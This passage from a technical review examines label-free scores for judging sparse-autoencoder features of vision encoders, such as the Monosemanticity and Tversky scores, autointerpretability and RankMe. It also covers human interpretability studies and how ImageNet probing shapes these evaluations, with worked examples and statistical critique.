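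This is better evidence than any rediscovery test can give, because later studies looked at other patients and other outcomes. But the clusters were chosen partly using patients' outcomes, so the choice of features wasn't label-free. The two clusters are also only similar, as the later one has fewer tumour cells. According to the 2023 study, a cluster can contain several kinds of tissue structure, so there may be no precise definition that fits all its patches.

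## Scoring features without labels, by machine and by people

Someone exploring a new collection of images has no annotations to check features against, but still has to decide which of several thousand features to look at first and whether the dictionary is good enough to use. Several scores need only the images and the activations. Researchers have also tested people directly, which takes longer but comes closer to showing whether anyone can understand the features.

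### Comparing a feature's images with a second encoder

If a feature responds to a single concept, the images that activate it should look alike. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turn this idea into the Monosemanticity Score. They embed every image with a second encoder and compute the cosine similarity s_nm of each pair of images n and m. They also rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With a_n as the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

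MS = Σ_{n≠m} a_n a_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} a_n a_m.

This is an average similarity in which a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly.

Suppose a feature is active on only three photographs in a large collection. Two show strawberries, with activations of 1 and 0.8, and the third shows a red button, with an activation of 0.5. The second encoder gives the two strawberries a similarity of 0.8. The button has a similarity of 0.2 to the first strawberry and 0.1 to the second. The pairs have weights of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so

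MS = (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.78/1.7 = 0.46.

If the third photograph were another strawberry, with a similarity of 0.8 to both of the others, the score would be 0.8.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. In a collection of 1,000 images, that would turn the 0.46 into 0.0000016, because nearly all the pairs have a weight of zero. But Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, so they almost certainly divided by the total weight.

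A study of 71 people compared the score with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of features. For each pair, three people saw the 16 images that most activated each feature and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the higher-scoring feature about 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90 per cent for the largest differences.

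The pairs covered small and large differences about equally, but in a real dictionary most differences are small. One dictionary had an average score of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. When features differed by that much, people agreed with the score roughly two times in three. People were also judging similarity, which is what the score measures, so the study doesn't show that they could name the features or predict where they would be active.

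SAE features scored much higher than raw coordinates. At CLIP's last layer, the coordinates averaged 0.01 and the SAE features between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the SAE. Stricter sparsity raised the score further but made reconstruction worse. With one active feature per image, the average was 0.37, but the SAE reconstructed only 31.3 per cent of the variance. With 50 active features, the average was 0.07 and the SAE reconstructed 74.9 per cent.

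Part of the gap between features and coordinates comes from the scoring formula. A raw coordinate usually varies around some middle value, so after rescaling, nearly every image has a sizeable weight. The score is then close to the average similarity between pairs of images in the collection. A coordinate whose 16 strongest images all showed koalas could still score about 0.01.

### How the second encoder affects the score

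In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between images in Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. It was 0.07 for a small DINOv3 model, 0.33 for the image-text model BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. CLIP's embeddings crowd together in one part of the space, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images get a high similarity. If CLIP gave the three photographs above similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, the same feature would score 0.73 instead of 0.46.

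The results of Pach and colleagues show the same shift. When a smaller CLIP model replaced DINOv2 as the second encoder, the average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for raw coordinates and from about 0.2 to about 0.6 for SAE features. People agreed with the two versions about equally often, so either can help rank the features within one dictionary, but scores based on CLIP aren't comparable with scores based on DINOv2.

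A deeper problem is that two pictures can share a property without being similar overall. A feature for motion blur might be active on a blurred car, a blurred dog and a blurred dancer. A person could name it easily, but the second encoder would probably give these images low similarities because they show different things. A feature that mixed up two similar breeds of dog, by contrast, would score well. Sorting a dictionary by this score would therefore tend to put features for objects and scenes first, and features for properties shared across them last.

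Very narrow features can also score well. A feature active on only two near-identical photographs would score almost 1. This may be why the widest dictionaries Pach and colleagues trained had the highest top scores, at 1.00, even though their average scores were lower than those of medium-sized ones.

### Overlap between active features

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the second encoder by describing each image with the SAE itself. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score takes its name from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed that the similarity of two things depends on the features they share and the features only one of them has. An SAE feature belongs to an image's set if its activation there is above that feature's average on the training images. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is

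T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|).

Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. A feature's score is the average of T over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

Suppose the first strawberry activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the button activates 1, 6, 7 and 8. The strawberries share three of the five features active on at least one of them, and the button shares one of seven with each strawberry. Feature 1 is active on all three images, so its score is the average overlap of the three pairs, (3/5 + 1/7 + 1/7)/3 = 0.30.

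They trained 18 SAEs on each of three encoders and compared the two scores feature by feature. With DINOv3, the correlation was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs. With CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, and they attribute the weaker agreement to CLIP's anisotropy. One DINOv3 feature, whose strongest images were a jumble of animals, textures, boats and food, had a Tversky score of only 0.05 but a Monosemanticity Score of about 0.3.

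They also tested whether features from higher-scoring SAEs had more effect on a classifier. For this test, which used labels, they fitted a linear probe to the SAE activations, switched off the features with the largest weights for a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. With CLIP and four features switched off, the drop had a correlation of 0.86 with an SAE's average Tversky score and 0.65 with its average Monosemanticity Score. With DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89.

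The number of active features could explain much of this, because having few of them could both raise the Tversky score and increase the drop in accuracy. The SAEs allowed 10, 32 or 64 active features per image, and switching off four of ten removes more information than switching off four of 64. Among the TopK SAEs, those with ten active features also had the highest Tversky scores.

The Tversky score doesn't solve the problem with motion blur either. A blurred car and a blurred dancer would have few other features in common, so the blur feature would still score low. The score works best for features that usually appear with the same other features, such as a bird-wing feature that appears with features for beaks and feathers. Filus and Pokuciński didn't test the score with people.

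Comparing dictionaries by T also needs care, because a dense dictionary can score well without having coherent features. If each feature is active on a share p of the images, independently of the others, T averages about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 when p is 1 per cent and 0.33 when p is 50 per cent.

### Predicting activations from an explanation

A written explanation of a feature should help someone predict where the feature will be active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea in 2023 to score explanations of language-model neurons. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapt it to images. Their autointerpretability score takes five steps:

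1. Train an SAE on patch embeddings.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have the captioning model LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give the model this explanation together with captions for the other five images and for five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
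5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For one feature, the model's explanation was green vegetation, and the score was 0.76. In four of the squares, the actual activations were 5, 5, 1 and 2, and the model predicted 9, 8, 0 and 0. Those four alone have a correlation of 0.98, even though the model badly overestimated the high ones, because correlation depends only on whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

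Chiaburu and colleagues used language models from Google's Gemma family. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the average score on one SAE was 0.35. Shuffling the captions reduced it to −0.01, so the captions carried useful information. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average on the same SAE was only 0.20. A low score may therefore come from a poor explanation, a vague caption or a weak prediction, as well as from a feature that makes no sense.

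The test can also be too easy because half the images are random, so an explanation can score fairly well just by separating the feature's strongest images from unrelated ones. A stricter test would use images that resemble the strongest ones but barely activate the feature. The scores also cover only the 200 features with the highest average activation in each dictionary, which excludes many rare features.

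Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with people on two features from an SAE trained on DINOv2 embeddings of bird photographs. One feature responded to branches and the other to water. Participants saw five images with the activations marked as low, medium or high, described the concept, and then predicted activations in ten more images per feature. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable explanations. Six of the 20 images had no activation, which left 14 for the correlation.

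Across these 14 images, the model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. The correlation is across images, not features, and suggests that people and the model did worse on the same images. But there were only two features, both easy to describe, so it can't show whether the score would rank a whole dictionary of features the way people would.

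### Whether the automatic scores agree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated several scores for 27 SAEs, covering three types of SAE, three encoders and three image collections. The Monosemanticity Score and the autointerpretability score didn't correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or the overlap between directions. They conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

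The SAEs limit what we can conclude from this result. The table gives the range of values for each type. Matching pursuit is a slower method that picks the direction that best fits what the earlier directions left unexplained, and does this 100 times per patch.

| Type of SAE | Active features per patch, out of 12,288 | Largest overlap between two directions | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability score |
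|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | about 6,150 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.003 to 0.106 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,440 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.002 to 0.058 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.0004 to 0.015 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

The plain SAEs had about half their features active on each patch. With DINOv2, they used about 6,150 features to describe an embedding of 384 numbers. The TopK SAEs were also much denser than the SAEs people usually browse, such as the DINOv2 dictionary with eight active features per token.

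The plain SAEs' dictionaries may hardly have changed during training. Their largest overlap was the same on all three image collections, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other encoders. Training on different images would be very unlikely to produce figures that match to four decimals. The figures are also close to what random directions would give, which is about 0.3 in DINOv2's 384 dimensions and 0.2 in the other encoders' 768. If the directions did stay close to their random starting points, the plain SAEs are better treated as a baseline than as examples of learned features. On bird photographs encoded by DINOv2, the plain SAE's autointerpretability score was 0.349, slightly higher than the matching pursuit SAE's 0.348.

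The Monosemanticity Score has a separate problem. Chiaburu and colleagues give the version of the formula that divides by the number of image pairs, which gives a low score to any feature active on few images. For all nine combinations of encoder and collection, the densest SAE scored highest and the sparsest lowest. They also found that raw DINOv2 coordinates scored higher than the features of a plain SAE, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found. The formula's bias towards density could explain this too, because raw coordinates are active on almost every image.

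Only the nine matching pursuit SAEs were sparse, and all nine had the same number of active features. For each encoder, their Monosemanticity Score was highest and their autointerpretability score lowest on the bird photographs. Any two bird photographs are fairly similar, whatever feature they activate, which raises the Monosemanticity Score. Captions of small squares of birds may be too alike to support good predictions, which would lower the autointerpretability score. So both scores seem to depend partly on the collection.

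The scores may well disagree for sparse SAEs too, but this comparison can't show it. It also uses one average per SAE, while someone browsing a dictionary needs to know whether the same features rank highly on both scores. The feature-by-feature results of Filus and Pokuciński are more relevant to that question, and show that two label-free scores can agree fairly well on sparse SAEs, at least when both measure how much a feature's images have in common.

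### A flaw in multiple-choice tests

Other researchers have asked people to predict activations directly. In a common version of the test, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new images activates it more strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used this test in 2023 to compare nine vision models.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows that participants can do well without understanding the feature. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new images does too, the other is probably the answer. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about the feature. If people needed to understand the feature,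 they would have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

The size of this advantage differs between models, which distorts comparisons. In the original test, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on the transformer. Those scores were 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 above the one for the transformer, so the order reversed. The reversal is uncertain, because each baseline has a margin of error of about two points. Even so, a three-point lead in a test of this kind isn't enough to call one model more interpretable than another.

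The finding also suggests another explanation for a result from the guessing test by Gu and colleagues, in which a language model did better when it saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. Some of that gain could have come from ruling out wrong answers rather than understanding the feature better.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They tested two encoders trained with class labels (ViT-S and ViT-B) and four general-purpose encoders that they call foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). All were about the same size except ViT-S, which was smaller. They trained a TopK SAE with 38 active features per patch on each encoder's embeddings of ImageNet images.

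For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps made by hiding random parts of the photographs. In the first task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis uses about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

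The score for the first task, called localizability, depends on how the clicked spot ranks among all the pixels of the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5p/p_μ if p is below p_μ, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If 70 per cent of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 91 per cent of the pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85. A click on a pixel higher than only 35 per cent scores 0.25.

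Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.4 in this example. A feature concentrated in a small area usually has a high p_μ, so the scale slightly underrates such features. A bigger worry is that people may just click on the main object. Showing some participants the explanation of an unrelated feature would reveal how well people can score that way.

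For the second task, CLIP compares each description with small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the feature is most active. A description's plausibility is its average cosine similarity to these crops. Plausibility ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and it averages 0.19 when a description is paired with another feature's images. A language model also measures agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives the median scores and the average confidence.

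| Encoder | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating these features and agreed least about what the features were. A person may find a feature's page in a browser convincing and still misunderstand the feature.

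### Whether supervised encoders are easier to understand

Colin and colleagues conclude that the four foundation models are less interpretable than ViT-B, a supervised encoder of the same size. ViT-B beats all four on localizability, plausibility and agreement, but the size of its lead in the clicking task depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 over DINOv3 and from 6.3 to 1.6 over CLIP. Both models also moved ahead of ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind.

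The descriptions give more consistent support. The result was similar when Colin and colleagues used whole photographs instead of crops. ViT-B also had the highest plausibility among the five encoders of similar size, and SigLIP the lowest, when they used six other image-text models.

The SAEs depend on the seed, which adds some uncertainty. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each encoder, between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second SAE. Restricting the analysis to those features changed no encoder's localizability by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised encoders stayed ahead.

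The choice of which features to show people matters more, because it depended on class labels. For each encoder, Colin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet classes and used it to measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and kept the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. Using the same photographs for all six encoders made the comparison consistent.

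This selection may favour the supervised encoders. Their training rewards features that separate named classes, so their most important features may well correspond to objects or parts of objects, which people can locate and describe. An encoder trained without labels may spread the same information over many features that are each harder to interpret alone. Its clearest features could concern lighting, texture or layout, which this selection would mostly miss. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that the features most useful for recognizing ImageNet classes are easier to understand in the supervised encoders. A second round with randomly chosen features would show whether the claim holds for whole dictionaries.

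### Locality and ImageNet accuracy

To find out what makes features easier to understand, Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated their heatmaps were. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they used

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. They call the average of H over an encoder's features its locality.

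Across the six encoders, locality had correlations of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature should be easier to understand if it highlights an ear instead of half the photograph. But the correlation with localizability is less convincing than it looks, because both scores come from the same kind of heatmap, and blurred heatmaps for one encoder could lower both. The correlation with plausibility is better evidence, since plausibility scores hardly changed when Colin and colleagues replaced the crops with whole photographs.

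They see DINOv3 as a sign that training for local features can make an encoder easier to understand, since its training includes a loss that preserves patch-level detail. But CLIP, which has no such loss, scores as well as DINOv3 on localizability and higher on plausibility. A fairer test would be to train the same encoder with and without the loss.

ImageNet accuracy correlated negatively with localizability (−0.48), plausibility (−0.60) and agreement (−0.48). None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated. But with only six encoders, an ordinary correlation has to be beyond about ±0.81 to reach significance. The 95 per cent interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with either a strong trade-off or no relationship. Accuracy at outlining objects in ADE20K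 also correlated negatively with these measures, and its correlation with plausibility, −0.77, was close to significance.

The same small sample makes the positive findings fragile. The main analysis contains 27 correlations across these six encoders, so one or two could reach significance by chance. Two properties went with higher scores, locality and a closer match between an encoder's similarities and people's judgements about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Six encoders are too few to separate these properties from each other, or either one from the effect of training on class labels.

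## What ImageNet probing measures and what exploration adds

ImageNet accuracy is still the usual measure of an encoder's quality, but it has no clear connection with how well people understand the encoder's features. Many label-free tools also depend on ImageNet in ways that are easy to overlook. Probing and label-free exploration are closely related, since probes and sparse autoencoders both work with directions in the same embedding space, and one can calculate how much each feature contributes to a probe's output.

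### How one test became the standard

Alain and Bengio designed linear probes to study the layers inside a network. Researchers who trained encoders without labels needed a way to measure how good the embeddings were. The training loss of many self-supervised methods gives little indication of this, as Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR*. A classification test gave researchers a common way to compare encoders. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, describe linear probing as the standard protocol, usually with ImageNet labels.

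Published ImageNet probing scores rose quickly. With the same ResNet-50 network, the self-supervised methods MoCo-v1 and DINO reached 60.6 and 75.3 per cent, though DINO trained for longer. The largest DINOv2 model later reached 86.5 per cent, and Siméoni and colleagues report about 88 per cent for the largest DINOv3 model. The DINOv2 and DINOv3 models are also much bigger and learned from far more images.

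### What the score leaves out

Each ImageNet photograph has one label, even if it shows objects from several classes. If a photograph of a desk is labeled "monitor" but also shows a keyboard and a mouse, a probe that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. The classes also cover subjects unevenly, with 118 kinds of dog accounting for 5,900 of the 50,000 validation images. An encoder could lose all information about stripes, blur or rust without scoring lower, unless that information helped separate the classes.

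Some labels are also wrong, so a probe that correctly classifies a mislabelled photo of a cat is marked wrong. The best encoders score about 88 per cent, and it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 12 per cent is due to encoder errors and how much to label errors.

A whole-image score can also hide problems with patch embeddings. DINOv3's developers had to correct such a problem. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) describes it as a wider pattern in which performance on patch-level tasks falls during long self-supervised training, even though classification generally improves. The final checkpoint is significantly worse at those tasks than the best earlier one.

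Finally, a probe shows what someone can read from the embeddings, which may differ from what a system uses. A probe might identify the type of camera that took a photo very accurately, even if a program that sorts birds with the same embeddings ignores this information. To find out whether the program uses a piece of information, someone has to change it and see whether the output changes, as Lim and colleagues did when they switched off features for sitting.

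### Splitting a class score into features

Leaving out the constants, a probe calculates its class scores as s = aWᵀ. Replacing the embedding a with an SAE's reconstruction zD, its activations times its dictionary, gives

s ≈ (zD)Wᵀ = z(DWᵀ).

The table DWᵀ has a row for each feature and a column for each class. The entry for feature i and class j is d_i · w_j, the dot product of the feature's direction with the class's row in the probe. Feature i therefore adds z_i(d_i · w_j) to the score for class j.

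Suppose a two-dimensional embedding space has three features: floppy ears (1, 0), water (0, 1) and wet fur (0.6, 0.8). A probe has the row (3, 1) for "retriever" and (−1, 3) for "otter". The dot products are:

| Feature | Retriever | Otter |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 3 | −1 |
| Water | 1 | 3 |
| Wet fur | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If a photograph activates floppy ears at 2 and wet fur at 1, its embedding is (2.6, 0.8). The retriever score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2.6 = 8.6, and the otter score is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1.8 = −0.2. Applying the probe to the embedding directly gives the same scores.

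The retriever scores 8.8 points higher than the otter. Floppy ears account for 8 of those points and wet fur for only 0.8, because wet fur also raises the otter's score. So a feature can add a lot to a class's score and still have little effect on which class scores highest.

Fel and colleagues measure a feature's importance over a whole collection of images by multiplying its average activation by its weight for the class. For a linear probe, several common attribution methods give scores proportional to this one, so the choice of method matters less than usual. The scores still depend on the images, so a water feature will seem more important in a collection of beach photographs than in one of living rooms.

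The calculation cannot assign the part of the class score that comes from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary, the unreconstructed part is almost 12 per cent of the variance, and a distinction between similar breeds could depend on it. The split also depends on the dictionary, so an SAE trained with another seed could divide the same class score differently.

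### Different features for different tasks

Fel and colleagues applied this method to probes for classifying ImageNet photographs, outlining objects and estimating depth. The probes relied on largely different features. The classification probe used the widest range of features in the dictionary and the depth probe used the narrowest, probably in part because a probe with a thousand classes has more outputs. For each task, the most important features had more similar directions than randomly chosen ones.

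Outlining relied on features for the edges of objects. Fel and colleagues studied the 100 features most relevant to depth by altering photographs in five ways, such as warping the perspective or smoothing away shadows, and measuring how the activations changed. They found three main groups of features, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and lighting, and to changes in fine texture. Many features responded to more than one of these, so the groups overlap.

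For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features for classification is active everywhere except on the object, yet depends on the object being present. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features.

A background patch can help identify a rabbit because the probe uses the class token and the average of all the patch embeddings. That average doesn't depend on which patches hold the evidence. Fel and colleagues interpret the features as a kind of negation, meaning roughly that the object is present but not in this patch. They suggest that spreading the evidence this way helps when something hides part of the object.

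Fel and colleagues' masking test shows that the features depend on the animal, but it doesn't test either of these ideas. Attention mixes information between patches, so background patches may contain information about the main object. An SAE could then learn separate directions for patches on the object and patches around it. One could test the claim about hidden objects by covering part of each animal and comparing the probe's accuracy with and without the "Elsewhere" features.

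Class labels helped with discovery here. The probe picked out a few features from 32,000, and people then noticed a pattern that the labels don't describe.

### Predicting clusters from labels

A linear probe predicts labels from embeddings. Laina and colleagues reverse this to find out whether an encoder groups images in a way that people can describe. They divide the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means, then train a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from everything known about the image. The score is based on the mutual information,

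I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels),

where the second term is the uncertainty about an image's cluster that remains once the labels are known. They estimate the second term from the classifier's errors on new images. An imperfect classifier makes this term too large, so the method tends to underestimate the information.

Suppose there are four clusters of equal size: red squares at (0, 0), blue squares at (0, 1), blue circles at (1, 0) and red circles at (1, 1). No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour does badly. Without labels, the uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to is 2 bits. Knowing the shape reduces it to 1 bit, and knowing both shape and colour reduces it to 0. Reverse probing therefore gives the maximum score to an encoder that groups "red squares", even if it has no single direction for "red".

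Laina and colleagues combined ImageNet's labels with automatic labels for other objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style. Encoders with higher probe accuracy usually had higher reverse-probing scores, but there were exceptions. Among the ResNet-50 encoders, DINO had a probe accuracy of 75.3 per cent and a normalized reverse-probing score of 68.7, while MoCo-v3 had a lower accuracy, 74.6 per cent, but a higher score, 71.5. Longer training raised SwAV's accuracy from 73.9 to 75.3 per cent, while its reverse-probing score fell from 69.2 to 68.8.

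The extra labels also revealed distinctions within ImageNet's classes. Two clusters both contained French horns, and the classifier distinguished them much better when it was given a label for whether there were people in the pictures.

Scene labels made less difference for the newest encoder, MoCo-v3. Adding them to the ImageNet classes raised its score by only 0.32 points, compared with 2.92 for MoCo-v1. Laina and colleagues conclude that the better encoders' clusters follow the ImageNet classes more closely, even though the encoders were trained without labels. This may be because researchers had long used ImageNet accuracy to choose between versions of their methods. The number of clusters may also contribute, since dividing photographs from 1,000 classes into 1,000 clusters leaves little room to split a class by scene.

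### Counting the classes that activate a feature

Label entropy, the class-based filter in SAE Explorer, applies a similar check to a single feature. A feature whose images come equally from four classes has a label entropy of 2 bits.

SAE Explorer's dog features, which mix breeds, had much higher entropy than features for other classes. The builder took this as a sign that the SAE separated the breeds poorly. But the score also depends on how finely ImageNet divides dogs. A feature that responds equally to 16 breeds scores 4 bits, but it would score 0 if all breeds counted as one class. Calculating the entropy at several levels of the WordNet hierarchy would show whether a feature mixes unrelated things or just responds to a category broader than ImageNet's classes.

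### Judging an encoder by the rank of its embeddings

Reverse probing and label entropy both need labels. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, wanted a score for people who have none. They measure how many directions the embeddings effectively use. Let σ_k be the singular values of the table of embeddings, which measure its extent along each of its main directions. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical problems, the score is

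RankMe = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j.

If four directions have equal singular values, RankMe is 4. If their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6. A low score can be a sign of dimensional collapse, a common failure of self-supervised training in which the embeddings vary along only a few directions. A linear probe can't restore the missing directions, so collapse limits how well the probe can separate many classes.

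Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. When they chose training settings with RankMe, accuracy was on average less than half a point lower than when they chose with ImageNet labels. Computing RankMe takes a couple of minutes and needs about 25,600 images.

The RankMe paper also reports results for two methods trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. For VICReg, choosing a setting with RankMe gave an accuracy of 36.89 per cent, compared with 35.63 using ImageNet labels and 36.96 using iNaturalist's own labels. For SimCLR, however, choosing with ImageNet labels gave the best accuracy, 28.60 per cent, compared with 27.14 using RankMe. ImageNet labels are therefore an imperfect guide to choosing settings for other collections, but RankMe isn't always better.

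Garrido and colleagues caution that a high rank is necessary for good performance but doesn't guarantee it, and that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same training method. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses it in roughly this way, for 30 CLIP models with different combinations of image and text encoders. Larger text encoders raised RankMe considerably, while the size of the image encoder had little effect. Linear-probe accuracy followed much the same pattern.

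#### Where RankMe fails

Thilak and colleagues object that a representation can have a high rank without containing useful information, since even a random function can spread images over many directions. In their tests on I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, the best model reached 70.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, but the model chosen using RankMe reached only 56.8 per cent.

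Thilak and colleagues' alternative, LiDAR, makes several altered copies of each image and treats each image as its own class. It measures how many directions separate different images better than they separate copies of the same one. Using LiDAR, they selected a model with an accuracy of 67.9 per cent. But they found an equally accurate model with RankMe when they calculated it on altered copies, so the copies may explain much of the improvement in that test. LiDAR still ranked the full set of models more accurately when they varied the settings systematically, though the two scores did about equally well when they chose the settings at random.

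RankMe is much less reliable for comparing unrelated models. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) found that RankMe failed to predict the ImageNet accuracy of more than 1,000 supervised models. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested 260 supervised and self-supervised models on six datasets. RankMe's rank correlation with linear-probe accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46, and was 0.22 on ImageNet.

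These comparisons go beyond what Garrido and colleagues recommend. Arputharaj and colleagues also calculated RankMe on the encoder's output, whereas the original version uses the output of a small extra network used in training. Developers usually discard that network before releasing a model, so someone choosing between public encoders can't use the original version.

#### Intrinsic dimension

Arputharaj and colleagues had more success with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape the embeddings form. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but a single angle locates any point on it. Embeddings can likewise use many directions and still have a low intrinsic dimension.

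They estimate it from each image's two nearest neighbours. If μ_i is the distance to the second divided by the distance to the first, the estimate for N images is

d = N / Σ_i ln μ_i.

In one dimension, half of the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the median ratio of these two distances is only about 1.07.

Lower dimension was associated with higher probe accuracy on all six datasets. The correlation was −0.63 on ImageNet, but only −0.18 on scenes and −0.21 on satellite images. Architecture and training method also affected how well the score worked.

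Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) argue in *IdEst* that estimates from two neighbours can be unstable. They instead connect all the points with the shortest possible network of lines and measure how the network's length grows with the number of images. Across 33 encoders, including CLIP models, the resulting estimate had a correlation of about −0.8 with probe accuracy on ImageNet and three other datasets.

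All these scores can be computed without labels, but researchers judge them by how well they predict accuracy on labelled classes. They make the usual test easier to run but don't broaden what it measures. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't indicate which visual properties the embeddings contain.

### Where ImageNet enters label-free tools

The four stages at which labels can enter also help to show where feature explorers depend on ImageNet. The table compares four projects.

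| Project | Training the encoder | Finding structure | Choosing what to show | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, DINOv2 | ImageNet guided the choice of images | SAE trained on ImageNet images | Labelled probes rank features by task | Reconstruction error, without labels |
| Colin and colleagues, six encoders | Class labels for two encoders | SAEs trained on ImageNet images | An ImageNet classifier selects features | People's clicks and descriptions |
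| Stevens and colleagues, DINOv3 | Some batches contained only ImageNet images | SAE trained on ImageNet images | ADE20K labels select the SAE and its best matches | ADE20K labels |
| SAE Explorer, CLIP | Captions | SAE trained on ImageNet images | Entropy of ImageNet classes helps to filter features | An unscored guessing game |

None of the four used class labels to train its SAE, but all four used ImageNet images, which people had collected to illustrate the classes. About one image in nine shows a dog. Training an SAE reduces its average error, which favors using many directions for differences between dogs and few for anything rare in ImageNet. If a user finds hundreds of dog features in a browser, the number may reflect the photographs more than the encoder.

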